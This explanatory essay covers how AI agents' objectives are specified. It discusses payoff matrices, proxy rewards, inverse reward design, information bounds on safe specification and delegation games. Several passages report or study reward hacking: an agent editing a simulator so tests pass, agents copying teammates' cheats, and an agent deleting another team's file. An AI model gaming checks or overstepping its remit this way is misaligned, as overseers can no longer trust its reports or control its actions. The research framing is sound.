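# Designing agent objectives when payoffs are too complicated to write down

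## Payoffs, utilities, and why an agent's payoffs are hard to write down

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. AI researchers use it to analyse, and sometimes to design, systems in which several software agents act at once, such as trading programs on one exchange, self-driving cars on one road, or assistants that bargain for different people. The theory starts from a payoff function for each participant, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) points out that researchers usually take this function as given. That is reasonable for chess, Go or poker, where the rules determine what each player gets. An agent that drives a car or matches kidney donors to patients has no such rules, so somebody has to choose its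 objective.

Choosing an agent's objective is difficult because nobody can write down in a simple form how good every outcome would be for the people the agent serves. The function that drives the agent's behaviour therefore often differs from what its designer wants. The difference is usually accidental, but it can be deliberate, since a person may do better with an agent that pursues something other than that person's own payoff.

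### A game and its equilibrium

A game in its simplest form consists of some players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a function for each player that turns every combination of strategies into a number. With two players and a few strategies the numbers fit in a table, called a payoff matrix. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give with the following payoffs (A's number comes first):

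| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If both cooperated, each would get 3. That change would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one player better off and none worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

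Players may also randomise, in which case they compare expected payoffs, and the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) recalls the standard result that two payoff functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other, meaning that multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. For example, doubling A's payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 4 and adding 10 gives 10, 12, 16 and 18, and A would have no reason to act differently. A's 3 and B's 3 therefore cannot be compared or added meaningfully until they are on a common scale.

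### What the designer wants, writes and gets

Textbooks describe a human player's goals with one function, but for an artificial agent we need to distinguish three. The raw payoff is how good an outcome is for the party the agent acts for, before anyone transforms or approximates that value. The proxy reward is the reward function a designer writes down as a stand-in for the raw payoff. The utility is the function the agent actually pursues in its behaviour.

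Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the step from raw payoff to proxy reward with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time, with the mug and everything around it unbroken. The designer may write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement, but does not include breakage. After what the designer wants and what the designer writes, Rudner and Toner's third level is the behaviour that people observe once the system runs. This is close to utility but not the same thing, because a robot that drops the mug may be pursuing the wrong goal or may have a weak grip.

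In real systems, too, the objective that designers write down can differ from what they want. When OpenAI rewarded an agent for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, the agent circled around point-scoring targets and never finished the race. Amazon built a tool that rated résumés by how similar they were to those of people the company had already hired. Because those people were disproportionately men, the tool learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

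The difference between proxy reward and utility is harder to see. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, explains how it arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with numerical rewards. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Training uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions, but the policy has no access to the reward when it chooses an action. Training thus selects policies that earned reward. If the resulting policy has a goal, that goal is part of the policy and is at best an accurate representation of the reward.

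The essay's example is an agent that learns to reach the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red. The experimenter then freezes the policy and moves the agent to mazes with blue exits and red objects. The agent may still find the exits, break down and walk into walls, or head competently for the red objects. In the last case, it has kept its skill and has been pursuing redness all along, although it was rewarded only for reaching a door. The essay compares this with evolution, which selected humans for replication but produced creatures who care about families and legacies and show little interest in donating sperm or eggs.

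The maze is a thought experiment, so it shows that such a gap is possible but not how common it is. The essay gives two reasons to expect a gap by default: many different goals fit the same training rewards, and a rough stand-in can be easier to learn than the reward itself. The essay does not assume that a given trained system has a goal at all. But even if a designer writes the raw payoff perfectly, the resulting agent may pursue something else.

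Several fields distinguish payoffs from utilities, but they use different terms. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) follows a convention in economics, where a "material payoff" determines which types of player flourish and a utility function, which need not be related to it, determines how they act. *Smart Transformations* (2015), also on evolution, calls these fitness and subjective utility. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrow from social psychology the terms "given matrix", for the payoffs set by the rules, and "effective matrix", for the same outcomes as a player values them. A payoff transformation, a rule that computes one player's utility from all players' raw payoffs, converts the given matrix into the effective one. Sourbut and colleagues study principals, the people or organisations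 that agents act for, and allow their payoffs to differ from the agents' payoffs.

| Source of the terms | Raw payoff | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* | material payoff | utility |
| *Smart Transformations* | fitness | subjective utility |
| McKee and colleagues | given matrix | effective matrix |
| Sourbut and colleagues | principal's payoff | agent's payoff |

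The rows are analogous, but their terms are not exact synonyms. Fitness, for instance, is reproductive success, which no one has to want. In every row, though, the left-hand function scores the outcome and the right-hand function determines the action.

A small gap between the two columns often does only a little harm with a single agent, but it can do a lot of harm with several. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so people care about the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's utility is that number plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. When both choose 7, each agent gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. If both are at 6, they get 8 each, and one that drops to 5 gets 9. The same incentive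 to undercut applies at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is quality 0, where each agent gets 2 and people get nothing. No agent's utility is more than 4 away from what people want, and with more quality levels the mismatch can be as small as one likes relative to the range.

### Why the raw payoff is hard to write

Size is the most mechanical obstacle. If each of n players has s actions, a full description of the game takes n·sⁿ numbers, which is 81 for three players with three actions each and 100 billion for ten players with ten actions each. Fewer numbers are enough when each payoff depends on only some of the players. In an example from *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), the 81 numbers become 27 when each player's payoff depends only on its own action and that of one other player. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*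 (2011) gives a larger example, in which agents build on plots along both sides of a road and care only about their own plot and those to the north, to the south and across the road. If each agent has three actions and there are ten plots on each side, this reduces the payoff entries per agent from 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, to at most 3⁴ = 81.

These savings are available only to a designer who already knows who affects whom. Researchers who estimate games from simulations typically settle instead for models with payoffs for only some combinations of strategies, according to the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024).

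Each entry also has to be a meaningful number. Conitzer observes that we cannot ask the people whose values an agent ought to reflect to rank exponentially many alternatives. A common shortcut is to assume that values add up, so that saving two patients is worth the sum of saving each. This requires a value for saving each type of patient, and it is unclear what units to use. Conitzer suggests asking for comparisons. Someone might hold, for example, that saving 100 patients of one type is as good as saving 103 of another. Even comparisons may fail to yield a scale. If one unit of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one unit of A should be worth six of C. If a person answers "five", each of the three judgements looks sensible, but no single payoff function can reproduce them all.

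Both problems assume that someone has listed the outcomes, which nobody has done for open-ended tasks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts, which economists and lawyers have long known to be incomplete. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The parties may not have thought of a contingency, may have decided that drafting a term for it wasn't worth the cost, or may have been unable to describe it in terms a court could verify. Similarly, reward designers overlook situations, save on engineering, and sometimes want a reward that no known learning method can use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

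Unlike an agent's objective, a contract between people has courts and customs to supply its missing terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can draw on similar background. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every pair of input and output. When other agents are present, the contract would also have to cover whatever those agents might do, and their designers may be strangers.

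Papers differ on whether human preferences could be written down even in principle. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that they are too complex to codify. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, published by the same researchers later that year, makes the milder assumption that a designer could in principle write out their preferences as a program, given enough time. Before doing that work, the designer does not know which program is right, a condition the paper calls specification uncertainty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises a doubt that more time would not remove, which is that a single person's preferences change, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other.

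The disagreement affects the choice of method. Designers can hope to recover a stable function indirectly, for example by treating a written reward as evidence of what they want, but if no such function exists, what they want changes while they are trying to infer it.

An agent's utility function can be as hard to write down as its raw payoffs. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, Clifton (2020) notes that some systems may follow a complicated set of rules of thumb that is hard to capture in a utility function. Clifton's examples are systems with humans in the loop and opaque agents produced by evolution-like training. Anyone trying to predict such an agent's behavior by solving a game would have no exact payoffs to use.

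Finally, a party may know its payoffs and have good reason to hide them. A state in a dispute knows more than its rivals about its own strength and its own costs of war, and it gains by exaggerating its resolve. Clifton discusses a theorem that gives conditions under which a peaceful settlement exists, but the theorem requires both sides to know the costs of war, and Clifton thinks those are likely to be private too.

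### What methods do with the numbers

How much these difficulties matter depends on what the payoffs are for. Their most basic use is to find equilibria. Suppose that A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and discount each later round by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the "grim trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against it, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defection is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/3 or more. If the true payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 5 instead of 4, the threshold would be 1/2, and a designer who wrote 4 and built agents with γ = 0.4 would expect cooperation that the true payoffs do not support.

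Repeated games also tend to have many equilibria. If each player acts according to the equilibrium it slightly prefers, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. One remedy is for the agents to choose a joint plan using a welfare function, a formula that combines the players' payoffs into one score. Clifton's research agenda describes this approach for two learning agents. Each agent has a disagreement value, which is the payoff it expects if they don't reach an agreement. Its gain from a plan is its payoff under the plan minus that value. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs, which is equivalent to maximising the sum of the gains. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller gain. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the gains.

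Suppose someone estimates that plan X gives A a gain of 6 and B a gain of 3, but B's gain is really 2.5. Plan Y gives each of them 4.

| Rule | Plan X (6, 3) | Plan Y (4, 4) | Choice | Choice if B's gain from X is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 8 | X | X (8.5 against 8) |
| Smaller gain | 3 | 4 | Y | Y (2.5 against 4) |
| Product | 18 | 16 | X | Y (15 against 16) |

An error of half a point in one entry reverses the product rule's choice and cuts A's gain from 6 to 4. The product rule's choice reverses once B's gain from X drops below 8/3, while the sum rule's choice changes only when that gain drops below 2. But the sum rule is sensitive to scale. If B's designer reports everything on a scale ten times as large, X becomes (6, 30) and Y becomes (4, 40). The sum now favours Y, by 44 to 36, and comparing the smaller gains now favours X, by 6 to 4. The product still favours X, by 180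 to 160.

The product rule therefore works without a common scale, which is an advantage when nobody can say how A's units compare with B's. However, it needs accurate estimates of the gains, which depend on the disagreement values as well as on the plans. If B's payoff without an agreement is actually more than one point higher than the designers assumed, both of B's gains shrink and the product rule switches to Y.

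So far both agents have used the same payoff estimates, but agents that each make their own may act on different numbers. *Collaborative game specification* (Clifton 2021) works through an example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers head for each other and the worst result comes when neither swerves. In each of two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. Each agent sees the true payoff matrix with its own random error and plays its part in whichever of these equilibria appears to have the larger sum of payoffs. Although both agents follow this rule in good faith, they crash a quarter of the time. Each agent's choice depends only on the sign of its error, not the size, so even tiny errors lead each agent to drive on half the time, and both do so in a quarter of cases.

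Agents can also clash even when they agree on all the payoffs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that designers may train agents separately, with different principles for choosing among mutually beneficial agreements. Suppose agreement X gives two agents gains of 6 and 3, while agreement Y gives them 4 each. An agent that maximises the sum of the gains will insist on X, and one that maximises the smaller gain will insist on Y.

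Once the agents have a plan, each needs a way to tell whether the other is keeping to it. Clifton's agenda lists several tests. An agent can check whether its counterpart's actions match the agreed policy, compare its own average reward with what the plan should yield, minus a tolerance, or train a model to estimate the probability that the counterpart is cooperating. If the test fails, the agent switches to a punishment policy. The reward test is useful when actions are hidden, but it depends on the agent's payoff estimate. Suppose mutual cooperation really yields 2.6 per round, but the agent's estimate is 3 and its tolerance is 0.2. The agent will then punish a partner that has done nothing wrong. The agent also needs to know its counterpart's payoffs to find the harshest punishment, which is the policy that minimises them.

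Clifton proposes that agents with mismatched estimates build a shared model before they act. Each agent reports its payoff matrix. If the reports are close enough, the agents average them and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game. Otherwise, they fall back on their default behaviour. This threat discourages each agent from skewing its report in its own favour, but it also means that some attempts to agree will fail.

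Clifton considers specifying such a model a major practical challenge when the situation is very complicated, and suggests extracting one from an already trained policy. Payoffs obtained this way would describe what the trained agent pursues, which is its utility. The raw payoff would still not be written down.

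## A written reward treated as evidence of what the designer wants

Trying to recover a raw payoff that nobody has written down assumes that one number per outcome can represent what the designer wants. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually accept this assumption. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated it as what is now called the reward hypothesis: whatever we mean by a goal, we can think of it as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions a designer's preferences must meet for this to be true.

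### Preferences that fit into one number

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. They start from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in economics:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
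- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when the designer mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet all four conditions have a utility function u, and the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. But u scores whole histories, while a learning agent receives its reward step by step. A designer could define each step's reward as the change in u, but computing that change would generally require remembering everything that had happened so far.

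Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same first step t in front of two possible futures has to scale the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on nothing except t. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

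for every step t and history h. The result also holds when the designer observes more than the agent does, in which case the designer computes the reward and passes it on.

Ordinary goals can violate the fifth condition. Suppose a designer wants a patrol robot to turn left at one of two junctions and right at the other, in either order. At the second junction, right is better than left if the robot turned left at the first, and worse if it turned right. Scaling a difference by a positive factor cannot reverse its sign, so no reward that depends only on the latest step can express this goal. The designer can easily fix this by letting the reward depend on a record of the first turn.

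Hard limits are more troublesome because they can lead to preferences that violate independence. Suppose a taxi operator wants as many trips as possible, provided that average energy use stays at or below 10 units. Plan A makes 5 trips on 10 units and plan B makes 8 trips on 12, so the operator prefers A. Now suppose the operator must choose between two lotteries, each a coin toss between one of these plans and plan C, which makes 2 trips on 6 units. The lottery with A averages 3.5 trips on 8 units, and the lottery with B averages 5 trips on 9. Both respect the limit, so the operator prefers the lottery with B, despite preferring A to B. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also violate continuity.

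Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, conclude from such cases that agents should receive vector-valued rewards, with a separate number for each objective. They were replying to a stronger claim, by David Silver, Sutton and two co-authors, that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. One of their arguments is that a weighted sum of objectives can fail to select the plan a designer wants. Suppose three driving plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the lopsided plans scores at least 5, while the balanced plan scores 4. A designer who judges a plan by its lower score wants the balanced plan, but no such weights select it.

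That designer still has a scalar payoff, the smaller of the two totals. It satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and generally fails only the fifth condition, because the value of more safety depends on how much speed and safety the plan has already accumulated. Absolute priorities are a better case for vectors. If no gain in speed could justify any loss of safety, however small, then continuity fails and no scalar utility can represent the designer's preferences. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but point out that each additional goal violates at least one of their conditions. The two papers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a designer's considered preferences ought to meet the conditions.

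Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on settling that question. If fuel becomes much more expensive, a car trained on one blended reward has to learn again, whereas a car that has learned good policies for many weightings can switch at once. Separate scores also let people other than the engineers set the trade-offs and revise them later. But the car still needs a rule for combining the scores each time it acts, and somebody still has to write each component. Keeping the scores separate also doesn't make a designer less likely to forget an objective.

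### Inferring the reward behind the reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for cases where a designer overlooks something when writing a reward. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favors keeping off the grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

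The proposed robot treats Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants, and interprets it in the light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. Each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of cells of each terrain that it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Alice has true weights w*, which she cannot write down, and she writes proxy weights w̃ while thinking about a training environment M̃. The robot assumes that she is more likely to choose a proxy the better the resulting behaviour is by her true standards in that environment:

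P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the route that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect choice. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w given what Alice wrote:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The term P(w) is the prior probability, φ̃ is the expected feature list of the route that w̃ produces in training, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy that Alice could have written. Dividing by Z(w) makes the robot compare how well Alice's proxy did with how well the alternatives would have done. Without this division, candidates that assign a high value to every route would gain probability just because their values are high.

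A small example shows what the robot can learn. The training map has two routes to the target, one over six dirt cells and the other a shortcut over four grass cells. Each dirt cell costs 1. Alice's true cost for a grass cell is either 3 or 1, with equal prior probability, and she can write either number in her proxy. She writes 3, which sends the robot over the dirt. If she had written 1, it would have taken the grass. With β = 0.5, the probabilities are:

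| True cost of grass | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Probability that Alice writes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6 | −12 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −6 | −4 | 0.27 |

The posterior probability that the true penalty for grass is 3 is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.27), or 78%. If the robot treated Alice as more reliable, with β = 2, the probability would be 98%.

Although the robot learns something about grass from Alice's proxy, it learns nothing about lava, because neither training route crosses any. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in every term and cancels. If the robot initially considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, it still does afterwards, even though the proxy gives lava a weight of 0.

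On the test map, the robot can take a shortcut over four dirt cells and two lava cells, or a detour over eight dirt cells.

| Lava weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 (Alice's proxy) | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward literally takes the shortcut. So does a robot that maximises expected reward over the posterior, because averaging over the weights discards the uncertainty that the inference uncovered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which is the detour.

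The result of worst-case planning also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the robot measures every route relative to the shortcut. The detour is better by 16 if lava is bad, worse by 4 if lava is neutral and worse by 24 if lava is good. Its worst case is −24 and the shortcut's is 0, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with the average features of the training behaviour. This works in the example because the training route contains no lava, so subtracting its value shifts every entry in the table by the same amount.

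The inference also takes a lot of computation, because finding Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every proxy that Alice might have written. One approximation samples a limited number of proxies. Another treats the training route as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, then applies inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a reward from behaviour.

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested these approximations in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In the simplest condition, where robots had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, those using inverse reward design avoided lava far more reliably than those that took the written reward literally.

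Another condition imitated reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its objective as written but defeats its purpose. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. At test time, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward should have relied on, so it went to a target that registered as one on both.

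In two harder conditions, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each cell instead of the indicators. When Alice fitted her reward directly to these measurements, the method worked about as well as before, and the robot avoided lava even though it had no category for it. When she first trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse. The classifier had to put lava into one of these three categories, sometimes "target", so the robot was reasoning from incorrect labels.

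These results come from a toy world, but they show fairly precisely what the method needs. The designer can leave out the value of lava, but she must supply the environment in which she tested her reward, a family of possible rewards that contains something close to the true one, and a reasonable model of her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot seeing terrain only as colour values would probably have no suitable reward in its family. Their model also treats errors as random, whereas real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. And a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things it didn't expect, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest improving the method by having the robot use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

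### How much a safe objective would have to contain

Inverse reward design leaves open how much a designer would have to communicate to make a very capable agent safe. Marklund and colleagues derived a lower bound on that amount in March 2026. In their model, a true reward r* assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂ once, before the agent learns about its environment, and the proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns exactly how each policy leads to outcomes and, without error, chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

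Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising an objective chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might make the world uninhabitable. They take the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value well above it, and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

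Their main theorem concerns the mutual information between r* and r̂, which is a lower limit on the number of bits that the designer must convey. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, this information is at least

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises that uninformed objective. The function D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two probabilities are. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could produce that outcome if it tried.

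The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose outcomes fall into a thousand groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. To be safe, the designer must make sure that the top-ranked outcome in nearly every group is good, which takes about a thousand times as much information as identifying one good outcome.

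How bad this is depends on quantities nobody has measured. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a modern developer could easily handle. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome for an agent that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of such outcomes. For D alone to reach a terabyte at the same threshold, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to begin with some 16 trillion zeros in binary. The theorem is sound, but the case that it matters in practice rests on these informal estimates.

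It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. This is plainly false of human preferences, and a second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and the theorem uses the chance that a cell is attainable instead of the chance that a single outcome is. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they are right, the factor 1/p stays the same. But the factor could be much smaller if attainability varied independently among outcomes that people value alike. For example, if a cell held a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent could reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the factor would fall from a million to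 about 1.6.

Inverse reward design is at the optimistic end of this range. It assumes that a few weights determine the value of every route, so one judgement about grass applies to all grass, whereas in the first theorem each patch would need its own.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but could not list every trick in advance. An incompetent agent would be safe here because it could hardly get a code change accepted.

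The remedy that they analyse follows from this. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is a harmless starting distribution, KL is a standard measure of how far P has moved from it, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. Their "Goldilocks' Law" holds that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ give a result better than the contemporary value, provided that there is at least some chance that the harmless policies differ in how well they do. Developers of language models already do something similar when they penalise a model for drifting away from an earlier version during training, or stop training early. The law guarantees that a suitable pressure exists and gives no way of finding it. Holding an agent back also gives up some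 of the benefit of its competence.

Another remedy is to stop assuming that the designer specifies the reward only once. The agent could take feedback as it acts and ask about outcomes it is unsure of, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed. The 2026 theorems do not cover agents that keep learning this way, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such learning would avert a catastrophe.

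Current agents exploit the literal wording of their tasks at very different rates. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate among the 20 models was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

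Such rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. On a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, its cheating probability was 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These low figures show that a highly capable agent need not cheat often on familiar kinds of tasks. They are weaker evidence about the loopholes that worry Marklund and colleagues, which no designer has thought to test.

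### Several agents, each unsure of its payoff

Everything so far involves one designer and one agent. When agents meet, each has to infer what its own designer wants and also predict what other agents facing the same problem will do. Suppose a second robot arrives on the lava map, and the detour is a single lane. If both robots take it at once, each loses 6 to the delay and gets −14 instead of −8. The first robot can avoid the jam by letting the other go ahead, which lowers its reward by 3, to −11. Waiting is better if the probability that the other robot takes the detour is above one half.

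To estimate that probability, the first robot has to know how the second treats its reward. A robot that takes its reward literally would take the shortcut across the lava and leave the lane free, while one that uses inverse reward design would take the detour. But if the second robot's designer tested it on maps with lava and still gave lava a weight of 0, the robot can reasonably infer that lava does it no harm, and it will take the shortcut. The first robot therefore also needs to know the second's training environment, which a competing company may keep secret. The second robot has to make the same guesses about the first, and if both decide to wait, they still meet in the lane.

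Game theorists usually model such situations as Bayesian games, in which each player knows its own payoffs and has a probability distribution over everyone else's. The agents described here don't fully know even their own payoffs, and separate designers may have given them different priors.

The caution that keeps one robot out of the lava can also lower payoffs when robots need to cooperate. Suppose two robots get 5 each for carrying a load together and 2 each for working alone, while a robot left holding the load by itself gets 0. A robot that plans for the average case will join in if it estimates a more than 40% chance that the other will help. One that plans for the worst case will refuse if any payoff it considers possible would lead the other to walk away. If both refuse for this reason, each gets 2 instead of 5.

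Another difficulty with vector-valued rewards is that a game may have no Nash equilibrium. When payoffs are single numbers, a game with finitely many players and strategies always has at least one, if players may randomise. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed when payoffs are vectors, even if all the agents know how the others weigh their objectives. A designer who keeps speed and safety separate, so that people can review the trade-off, may therefore have no equilibrium to use in predicting what a group of such agents will do.

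Agents that see one another's work can also adopt each other's interpretations of a task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat pass the automated check, 94% cheated as well. They may have taken the pass as some evidence of what the designer would accept, but most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which should have been evidence against it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Many of the agents that copied cheats rarely cheated when working alone, so a designer who tests agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will cheat as a group.

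## Two cars and their passengers: when agents play a different game from their principals

Even when an agent knows exactly what its principal wants, the result also depends on what other agents do. Sourbut and colleagues study this with delegation games, in which each principal leaves every decision to one agent and the agents then play against one another. The agents' utilities determine what happens in the game, and the principals' raw payoffs determine how good the outcome is.

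### Two cars choose a route

Two self-driving cars, each with one passenger, can take either the autobahn (A) or a road along the beachfront (B). A car's utility reflects speed and comfort. It is 6 for A and 2 for B, minus a congestion penalty of 3 if both cars take A or 2 if both take B. The passengers have tastes of their own, and Sourbut and colleagues give the following numbers (car 1 and its passenger come first):

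| Routes | Cars' utilities | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

If car 2 takes A (the autobahn), car 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B (the beachfront). If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Car 1 therefore prefers A whatever car 2 does, and car 2 likewise prefers A whatever car 1 does. Both take the autobahn, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If car 1 had taken the beachfront instead, the passengers would have got 4 and 6, the best outcome in the table for both. The cars disagree over the best plan even though their passengers don't, because each car prefers to have the autobahn to itself.

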